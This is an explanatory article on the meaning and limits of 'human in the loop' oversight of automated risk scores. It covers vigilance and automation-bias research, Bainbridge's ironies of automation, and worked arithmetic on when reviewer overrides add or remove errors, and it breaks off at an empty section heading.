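# The human in the loop and the limits of human oversight of automated risk calculations

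## What does "human in the loop" mean, and what does an automated risk calculation do?

A human in the loop is a person whose approval an automated system needs before its output takes effect. The phrase comes up when computers estimate danger, such as the chance that a prisoner will reoffend, that a violent partner will attack again, or that an air strike will kill civilians. The estimate is usually a risk score, a number or band that a computer calculates from recorded facts. Scores are sometimes wrong, so police forces, courts and armies give someone the job of checking them, and often cite that person as the reason the system is safe. Researchers in aviation, psychology, law and computer science have studied for decades whether people can do this job.

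### Where the phrase comes from

Engineers used "loop" literally, to mean a circular path of signals. For example, when a mechanical arm on the sea floor takes a nut off a bolt, a sensor measures how hard the nut resists a pull. A computer, the controller, compares the measurement with a limit and, if the nut still holds, signals the motors, or actuators, to make another half-turn. The sensor then measures again. No person is part of this loop. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how an operator could run such machines from a distance. Under what Sheridan called supervisory control, the operator joins the loop from outside. He monitors the computer's reports, sends it new instructions from time to time, and can take manual control of the arm.

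The phrase was in use by the 1960s. Pedelty (1965), in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, a report to NASA, sorted control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. Engineers, Pedelty wrote, repeatedly got a system working with a human in it, found out what the human did to control it, and designed machinery to do the same. If the machinery proved precise and reliable enough, they could take the human out. If not, the human stayed, with less tedious work to do. Pedelty's example was the autopilot, which held the aircraft steady while the pilot navigated and kept clear of storms and other aircraft. In this account, the human does the work that nobody has yet managed to automate, and the pilot was not there to guard against the autopilot.

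That came later, as automation took over more of the flying and pilots became its supervisors. Keeping pilots in the loop then became a way to prevent accidents, and researchers worried about crews who were "out of the loop" and no longer knew what the aircraft was doing. Barshi, who writes on aviation safety, says the field still struggles to return supervisors to direct control in time when the automation does something unexpected.

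Military writers took up the phrase for a different purpose, to say who may authorise force. Many of them also meant a different loop, the fighter pilot John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009, a long-range plan for drones, forecast that computers would cut this cycle to micro- or nanoseconds. It also forecast that humans would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions with the power to override them. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published definitions that *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still takes as the general meaning. An in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon delivers force by itself, under an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

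In machine learning, the human in the loop has a more modest role. *Human In The Loop*, a reference entry from the engineers' association IEEE, describes people who annotate data or review a model's outputs. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, includes anyone who marks an email as spam, which helps train the filter but gives that person no power to stop it. Within a page, the article moves between senses of the phrase, from Sheridan's control systems to workers who label images, and then to experts who oversee "killer robots" and credit scores. In this oversight role, the human is there to catch the system's mistakes and to answer for any harm. For example, a clerk might see from a photograph that a credit applicant is an adult whose age someone mistyped. Because the phrase covers the pilot, the officer who authorises a strike and the worker who labels images, a listener can easily assume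 that one of them has the powers of another.

### In, on and over the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the positions by what causes the output, without relying on the picture of a loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The practical test is what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux apply it to two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. On one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. On the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The scale presents this as one more small increase in automation, but if the human does nothing, the computer takes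 no action in the first case and goes ahead in the second.

"Over the loop" is used more loosely. Some writers use it to mean the same as "on the loop", and others use it for a person who sets limits before the system runs or audits its record afterwards. Baum and Laux class both jobs as "on the loop", though they point out that neither lets a person change a decision while the system is making it.

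Each of these labels depends on which decision the speaker means. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, illustrate this with a lift. If its task is to travel to the requested floor, there has been no human in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in a car with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop for driving but on the loop for keeping distance from the car ahead.

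The work also differs among "overseers", the general word for people who have to monitor, review or override an automated system. Monitoring means watching the system, mostly while nothing is wrong. Reviewing means judging whether a single output is correct, which requires evidence beyond the output itself. Overriding means changing what happens, which requires authority, time and a control that works. An overseer may have only some of what these tasks require. For example, a clerk with the complete file may have no power to change the result, or a guard may have a stop button but no way to know when to press it.

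*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the mathematics of computability to describe such differences. It treats the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can query. In trivial monitoring, the human has no effect on the program's answer. In a set-up with a single human action at the end, the program reduces the whole case to one question, and the human's reply is the result. In the most involved kind, the program can query the human repeatedly, and each question depends on the earlier replies. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that safety and legal status vary greatly between these arrangements, although all of them can be called "human in the loop".

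### A risk score from start to finish

In an invented example, a police force wants to know which victims of domestic violence will be assaulted again within six months. An analyst goes through several thousand old cases, finds which recorded facts were more common when another assault followed, and gives each fact a weight. An officer who takes a new report then answers six yes-or-no questions about these facts, and a computer adds up the weights of the "yes" answers.

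| Question | Weight | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report of violence against the same victim? | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Weapon in this incident? | 3 | No | 0 |
| Threat to kill? | 4 | No | 0 |
| Separation in the past six months? | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Heavy drinking or drug use? | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suspect out of work? | 1 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | **7** |

A total of 0 to 4 is "low", 5 to 9 "medium" and 10 to 15 "high". A low-risk victim gets a leaflet, a medium-risk victim gets a weekly phone call, and a high-risk victim gets daily patrol visits and help in applying for a protection order. This routine, from the questions to the actions, is called the risk procedure. In this case the screen shows "medium" above two buttons, "confirm" and "change". The officer presses "confirm", and the weekly calls begin. If she had pressed "change", chosen "high" and typed a reason, she would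 have made an override, a decision that departs from the system's output.

The officer had influenced the score before she reviewed it. The victim was unsure whether something the man said amounted to a threat to kill. The form has no box for "unsure", so the officer put "no". A "yes" would have added four points, bringing the total to 11, which is rated "high".

To test the bands, the force follows 1,000 cases for six months. For simplicity, suppose that the calls and patrols do not affect what happens.

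| Band | Cases | Cases with another assault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| Medium | 300 | 42 | 14% |
| High | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **100** | **10%** |

The bottom row gives the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole population, as 10 percent. If "high" is the alarm, the 60 people out of 100 in that band who suffered no further assault are false alarms. Of the 100 people who did suffer another assault, 60 were in the lower bands, and these are misses. With the same six questions, the force can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. If it lowered its threshold to raise the alarm for "medium" as well, misses would fall from 60 to 18 and false alarms would rise from 60 to 318.

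A score is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as the score implies. If the force tells its officers that "high" means a 40 percent chance of another assault, and about 40 of every 100 new high-risk cases bring one, the band is calibrated. A calibrated score can still miss most of the danger, as this form does. Calibration describes groups of cases, so no single case can prove the score wrong. A victim in the low band who is assaulted again may be one of the expected 3 percent.

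Calibration can also fail when the form moves. Suppose a quieter district adopts it, with a base rate of 2 percent. Assume that the form still flags 40 percent of the truly dangerous cases and, as before, 60 in every 900 of the others, or about 6.7 percent. The share of alarms that are correct is then:

(0.02 × 0.40) ÷ (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.067) ≈ 0.11

In 1,000 cases, that comes to 8 correct alarms and about 65 false ones. The questions and weights are the same, but "high" now means an 11 percent chance instead of 40 percent.

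The 1,000 cases also provide a baseline for judging overrides. An officer who raised medium cases to high at random would pick out a real danger 14 times in 100. One who lowered high cases at random would be right 60 times in 100 and would take patrols away from the other 40 people, who needed them. To improve on the form, an officer has to know something relevant to the danger that the six answers leave out.

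### The human in the loop as a reassuring figure

Public statements about the human in the loop include little of this detail, and none of those quoted here specifies a workload or a time limit. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) quotes Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce, who wrote that people aren't always rowing the boat but are "very much steering the ship". Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* presents the approach as "ensuring" that high-stakes tasks benefit from human judgment. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, collects similar lines from officials. In 2021 a colonel responsible for defences against small drones told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop".

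Writers often use Stanislav Petrov as a real example of a human in the loop. In 1983 he was on duty in the Soviet air defence forces when alarms indicated an American nuclear attack, and he correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen retell the story in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) to show how much the role requires. Petrov understood the limits of the machine's analysis, and he had 30 minutes to decide. Leins and Kaspersen doubt that someone watching a system that acts in milliseconds could do the same.

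The phrase sets no such conditions. DiNapoli complains that a person counts as in the loop whether "awake or asleep at the switch". Crootof and colleagues leave effectiveness out of their definition because lawmakers so often put people into automated decisions without making sure that they can do anything useful. They list nine roles for such a person, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, taking the blame, and just preserving a human job, which they call the "warm body" role. Officials also seem to use the phrase more often than it appears in their rules. DiNapoli finds it nowhere in US defence department policy, and *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, finds it once.

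Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go further and argue that the phrase is false for most decision systems. Their title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language that mentions a human to show a system in the best possible light. The argument starts from Sheridan's machine, where information comes in from the sensors and instructions go back to the actuators, so that the path ends where it began. Decision systems generally have no return path, and so no loop for a human to be in. Information arrives from many places, a decision goes out, and nobody expects the outcome to be reported back to each source. In the invented police example, the answers on the form come from a victim, the band goes to a patrol unit, and the officer who pressed "confirm" may never hear whether another assault followed.

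Wilson and colleagues think an everyday meaning adds to the confusion. Keeping a friend in the loop means keeping them informed, without expecting them to do anything, whereas the purpose of a control loop is action. So a company can truthfully say it has a human in the loop because someone receives the alerts, while its customers take this to mean that someone is in control. The company may also have a legal motive for saying this, since some European data rights apply only to decisions made without human involvement. Wilson and colleagues do recognize one real loop, in systems that learn from people's corrections as they run. But they consider these systems far from ready for serious decisions, and the corrections are meant to improve the model and don't provide oversight.

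However, the return path seems to be missing because of how organisations run these systems, and they could run them differently. A police force could send each officer the six-month outcomes of the cases she had confirmed, which would complete the loop, although slowly.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" can also be defended without the image of a circle. Baum and Laux dislike the metaphor as well, but their distinction between a gate and a switch doesn't depend on it. Suppose the only officer on duty goes home sick. If her approval is a gate, the case waits without a risk band and the victim gets no calls. If her role is only a switch, the "medium" rating takes effect without her. Anyone who staffs the police station or depends on it needs to know which arrangement applies, and "in the loop" and "on the loop" are the usual terms for the two.

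From a term like "human in the loop", a listener learns who must act but not how well that person does it. Baum and Laux describe someone who has to click "approve" on every decision and does so without any real judgment. No decision goes through without that click, but Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer. Wilson and colleagues want readers to ask anyone who applies the phrase to a working decision system what effect the human has on the decisions and what evidence there is for that effect.

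## Can a person keep watching a machine that is nearly always right?

Someone who monitors a reliable machine spends most of the time watching it work properly. Psychologists have studied this kind of job since the Second World War and found that people get worse at it in several ways. Their attention declines over a long watch, and they check the machine less as they come to trust it, so they are more likely to miss a failure. They also lose track of what the machine is doing and, over a longer period, lose the skill to do its work themselves, so they may be unable to deal with a failure even when they notice it.

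### Waiting for rare events

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his first results in 1948. His "clock test" imitated the monotony of the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step every second, and occasionally skipped a step. The observer had to report each skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, so about one movement in 100 was a signal.

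Mackworth's observers missed more skips after the first half-hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume on teams such as tank crews, puts the initial drop in accuracy at about 10 percent, with a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored performance completely. In one version, the observers also had to wait for a telephone call, and they improved sharply when it came and they were told to try harder. In another, Mackworth told them to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a "danger zone", but this made no difference.

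Many later experiments confirmed this decline, called the vigilance decrement, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. Observers may lose some of their ability to tell a skip from an ordinary step. Or they may see the skips as well as before but want to be surer before they report one, in which case their false alarms also become rarer. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, this growing caution often accounts for the decline, perhaps because people at first expect too many signals and then learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this idea. They add that some observers may stop looking for a while, and they doubt that any single explanation will cover every case.

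If caution is the cause, part of the decline is reasonable. A police officer who has confirmed several hundred "low" ratings without incident has good reason to think the next one is right too. But she will also want stronger evidence before objecting to a rating, so she will confirm more of the few that are wrong.

Some monitoring jobs are less dull than the clock test. In several experiments from the 1960s, people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline, although they missed some signals throughout. When other experimenters made observers watch three displays at once, performance fell from the first signal. People also detect fewer of the important events when more events go by per minute, even if the proportion of important events stays the same. Klein and Feltmate advise caution in applying laboratory results to jobs that differ from the laboratory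 tasks.

### Checking less as trust grows

Mackworth's observers had no machine to help them, but in the early 1990s Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America studied people who had to find only what a computer had missed. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They steered a target with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. The computer corrected most malfunctions, but when it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

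*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 people in all, on how well people notice malfunctions that a computer misses. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For some participants the computer always caught 14 (87.5 percent), for others it always caught 9 (about 56 percent), and for the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. People with the alternating computer soon caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. Those with a constant computer caught far fewer. This gap took about 20 minutes to appear and widened over the session. The researchers called the effect complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant because it has been reliable.

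The experimenters told both groups to focus on steering and fuel but also to supervise the computer, which they described as not completely reliable. Since both groups received the same instructions, these can't explain why one group caught so many more failures. The instructions may still have affected how participants divided their attention. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people the gauges as their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability was constant. So the participants could do the monitoring, but when they were busy, they gave their attention to the tasks the computer wasn't doing.

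More puzzlingly, people watched the 56 percent computer about as poorly as the 87.5 percent one. A good record alone doesn't explain this complacency, since the 56 percent computer missed seven malfunctions in every block. The 1992 report suggests that people form a view of a machine early and keep it as long as the machine behaves consistently. However, neither computer was nearly as reliable as a modern autopilot, so the experiment reveals little about how people oversee machines that are, say, 99 to 99.9 percent reliable.

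*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the later research and concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The paper relates complacency to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice in a particular case.

### Losing track of what is happening

An overseer who notices a failure then has to understand it. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies pilots and other operators, uses the term situation awareness for perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A driver with good situation awareness has seen the lorry ahead, realises it is slowing, and expects it to turn.

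Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. Some participants made every choice themselves, some watched the program choose, and others had levels of control in between. Then the program failed, and they had to carry on alone. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide. People under full automation had perceived the relevant facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mostly to a change from working on the problem to passively receiving the answers. A person may therefore watch the screen the whole time and still have no clear idea of what to do next.

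Understanding also takes time to rebuild. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on automated vehicles and other dangerous systems, reports that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another activity before they take over the car. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 750 metres in that time. Drivers can grab the wheel much sooner, but they may do so before they understand why they need to.

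Saghafian and colleagues also discuss what Endsley calls the "automation conundrum". As engineers make a system more reliable, its operators pay less attention to it and become less able to step in when it fails.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of these problems is older than most of the experiments. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch over temperatures, pressures and flows that a computer controls. Her argument about skill can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

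1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the operator with the others, and with the job of monitoring the automation.
2. The operator has to take over when something is wrong, and this usually takes more skill than routine operation.
3. People keep a skill only if they use it.
4. Automation takes away the routine work in which operators used their skill.
5. So operators get the hardest work after losing the practice that prepared them for it.

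The first premise matches Pedelty's account from 1965. For the third, Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process from one level to another smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshot the target in both directions. An operator who has only monitored for years may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

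People also recall facts more easily if they use them often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and then forgot. Operators need to know the current state of the plant too. In manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no time to do this. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience.

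A second argument is that people are poorly placed to check a computer that was installed because it makes some decisions better or faster than they do. They can't repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If their judgment was too poor for the original decision, there is little reason to trust it to pick out the bad results. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Even requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

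Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong for this kind of monitoring. She cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, but Mackworth's observers still detected many of the signals even as they got worse. Her second argument also assumes that the overseer has no better information than the computer. A clerk who sees from a photograph that someone mistyped a credit applicant's age can catch the error without being better than the computer at calculating credit risk.

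The argument about skill holds up better, though it doesn't apply everywhere. Bainbridge noted that if operators can shut a process down cheaply and safely, the system can shut it down automatically, and nobody needs the skill to rescue it. If a failure develops within seconds, no human can respond in time, and engineers have to automate the response or not build the plant. The argument matters most when a process can't simply be shut down but people have time to respond, as with an aircraft in flight. Operators can also practise in other ways, but this costs money. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

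### Recent evidence from medicine and driving

Bainbridge had little direct evidence that automation causes skilled people to lose their skill. A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, offers some. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it for only some examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

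| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The drop of six percentage points in unaided examinations is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

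The study was observational, however, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with a heavier workload may be more tired or hurried. The bottom row of the table gives some support to this objection. In most randomised trials, doctors find more adenomas with AI than without it, but in this study they found fewer with AI than they had before they started using it. Either the loss of skill was too great for the software to make up for, or the workload or mix of patients had changed, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

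Someone who has done thousands of examinations is also unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. So if AI did cause the drop, a change in habits seems more likely to me than a loss of knowledge.

Doctors used to waiting for the software to mark a spot may search less actively when it is off. Searching less actively would still harm patients, but it would probably be easier to reverse.

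Findings from research on driving also conflict. Many cars can now steer and keep their distance while the driver supervises, which was also the job of the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to reconcile the findings in a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. In some earlier studies, but not all, drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. Some researchers found that supervising the car left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. A driver who still has to concentrate as hard as before gets less relief from the automation than its name implies, but may also be less likely to stop monitoring the car.

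### Fewer failures despite worse monitoring

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. With more automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation and the people had less work, which is a reason not to go back to doing everything by hand. When the automation failed, people who had more of it performed worse and had less situation awareness. The harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information, as many risk procedures do by attaching a required action to each score.

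Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found a similar trade-off among 30 people in a simulated control task. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions and worked properly, but participants then recovered less well when it failed. Performance was also worse when the human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

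The trade-off may not hold in every workplace. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex plant from experiments like these. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the trade-off did not appear among operators in a realistic control-room simulator.

Even where monitoring does get worse, the total number of failures can fall. Let *r* be the share of problems that the machine catches, and *h* the share of the remaining problems that the person catches. The share that both miss is:

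(1 − *r*) × (1 − *h*)

In the 1992 flight simulator experiment, the better computer missed 2 of the 16 malfunctions in a block, so only 2 would have gone uncorrected with no one watching. The worse computer missed 7, so its overseer had to catch 5 of them, or 71 percent, to do as well. An organisation can therefore easily have fewer failures with a better machine, even if its overseer is less attentive.

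This calculation treats all failures as equally serious and assumes that the machine keeps working at its usual rate. In the last 20 minutes of the experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched off the computer's monitoring. People who had worked with a constant computer began to catch more malfunctions, but never as many as those who had worked with the alternating one. The 1992 report warns that complacency could have the same effect after a system that is at least 99 percent reliable fails completely. Years of small gains in routine operation may not make up for one such failure in an aircraft or a power station.

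The formula also shows a common mistake in safety claims. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 cases. Its developer tests some reviewers on a batch of files in which half contain errors, and they catch 90 percent. The developer announces that only 1 error in 1,000 cases will get past both the system and the reviewers. But in daily use, errors are rare and the reviewers have other work. If they catch only 20 percent, they prevent 2 errors in every 1,000 cases instead of the promised 9, and 8 get through.

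## Can a reviewer tell which risk scores are wrong?

Reviewers who correct only 2 in every 10 wrong scores may not reduce the total number of errors, because they also overturn scores that were right. Each time they do, they add an error.

### How review can add errors

Suppose a police force produces 1,000 risk scores, of which 50 are wrong. A score is wrong if the true facts would have put the case in a different band, as when an officer enters "no" for a threat to kill that the man did make. For simplicity, there are only two bands, "low" and "high", so overturning a score always either corrects an error or creates one.

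A reviewer corrects 60 percent of the wrong scores, which is 30, but also overturns 10 percent of the 950 right ones, which is 95. The number of errors is now:

50 − 30 + 95 = 115

The reviewer made the right decision on 885 of the 1,000 files, but only 30 of the 125 overrides were improvements, so the total number of errors more than doubled.

Let *e* be the share of scores that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong scores that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right scores that the reviewer overturns. Review breaks even when the errors removed equal the errors added:

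*h* × *e* = *f* × (1 − *e*)

*f* = 0.60 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.032

So this reviewer can overturn at most about 3.2 percent of the right scores, or 30 out of 950, without adding more errors than they remove. The limit is lower for a more accurate system. If only 10 scores in 1,000 were wrong, it would be 0.6 percent.

### Ability and threshold

The obvious advice to this reviewer is to object less often. Signal detection theory, developed for problems such as reading a radar screen, shows how much that would help. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) have applied the theory to the oversight of AI.

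The theory assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with some doubt. Wrong scores raise more doubt on average, but some right scores look odd and some wrong ones look normal. The reviewer's ability to tell wrong scores from right ones is measured by how far apart the two groups are in the doubt they raise. The threshold is the amount of doubt at which the reviewer objects. A reviewer with a lower threshold catches more of the wrong scores but also overturns more of the right ones. Mackworth's observers may have lost some of their ability to discriminate, or they may only have raised their threshold.

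In the standard model, doubt follows a bell curve for each group, and both curves have the same width. The measure of ability, *d′*, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It can be worked out from the two rates, where *z* turns a share into a position on the curve:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*) = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53

If the reviewer keeps this ability and only raises the threshold, the results change as follows.

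| Right scores overturned | Wrong scores corrected | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 2% | 30% | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 1% | 21% | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| 0.4% | 13% | 7 | 4 | 47 |

The last row shows about the best this reviewer can do, which is 3 fewer errors per 1,000 files. A reviewer with twice the ability, using the best threshold, could bring the errors down to about 20. That improvement would require better evidence, for instance from a call to the victim, rather than greater caution.

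### When one error is worse than another

So far, every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that leaving a person in danger unprotected is ten times as bad as sending patrols to someone who doesn't need them. Suppose also that all 1,000 scores are "low" and the reviewer can only raise them. The 50 wrong scores then belong to people in danger who will get no protection unless the reviewer raises their scores. Without review, the total harm is 50 × 10 = 500. With the original reviewer, it is 20 × 10 + 95 = 295.

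Review is now clearly worthwhile, and it would be worthwhile at any ratio above about 3.2 to 1 (95 ÷ 30). The 10 percent rate of false overrides, which seemed reckless before, is close to the best threshold for a reviewer of this ability. The most cautious threshold in the table would leave the harm at about 434.

Now suppose that all 1,000 scores are "high" and the reviewer can only lower them. The 50 errors lead to needless patrols, with a total harm of 50. The same reviewer corrects 30 of them but also takes protection away from 95 people who need it, so the harm rises to 20 + 95 × 10 = 970. A force with these priorities should therefore let officers raise a score on fairly slight doubt but require strong evidence before they lower one. Its policy should state these requirements, not only that officers can override the score, because they determine whether the overrides help.

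### Do people have the ability?

In one of the earliest experiments on this question with risk scores, Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would break the conditions of their release before trial. Workers who saw a computer's risk estimate still predicted less accurately than the computer did alone. They were also poor judges of how accurate the estimates and their own predictions were. The estimates led them to make higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

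Results were better on other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

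On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

This division is especially clear in one research team's experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example. The interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same for each task.

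| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both tasks the AI got 27 answers in 100 wrong. With the hotel reviews, people left 31 wrong, so they introduced four more errors than they corrected. With the birds, they left 10 wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

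This gives some support to Bainbridge's argument that people are poorly placed to check a computer that decides better than they do. But whether human review "works" depends on the alternative. When the AI was better than the people, the combination still beat people alone by 0.74. Combining doctors with such an AI therefore improves accuracy if the hospital would otherwise rely on the doctors, but reduces it if the hospital would otherwise let the AI decide. The comparison with the AI alone is a little harsh on the combination, because picking the better performer after the experiment favours whichever one was lucky, and an organisation often doesn't know in advance which is better.

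Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked only a small part of the agents' work. Still, the two collections of studies hardly overlap, so their agreement is some evidence for the pattern.

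### Following wrong advice

Even a person who could spot an error may not look for it, or may see it and still accept the machine's output. Automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no alert.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found two kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions, and others worked without one. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without one. Students with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and gauges they knew were fully reliable.

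Expertise helps reviewers spot wrong scores, though less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

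| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating after about 20 percent of the right suggestions, which means they overturned them, and they corrected about 20 percent of the wrong ones, as they would if they objected at random. They may have noticed more errors than this, since the scale has several categories and a reader can replace one wrong category with another. The very experienced radiologists overturned right suggestions nearly as often but corrected more than twice as many wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just readier to object. Even they added about as many errors as they removed.

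Experienced people can also ignore good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists looked for a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Before they had AI help, they misdiagnosed 20.6 percent of the severe cases. The AI correctly identified every case that independent assessors confirmed as severe, but the cardiologists' reporting changed little when they could see its results, particularly among the most experienced. The AI improved agreement between doctors and shortened reporting times. Still, a hospital that chose only reviewers who readily overrule the AI would risk losing some of the AI's correct diagnoses.

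### A heart-sound AI that kept getting worse

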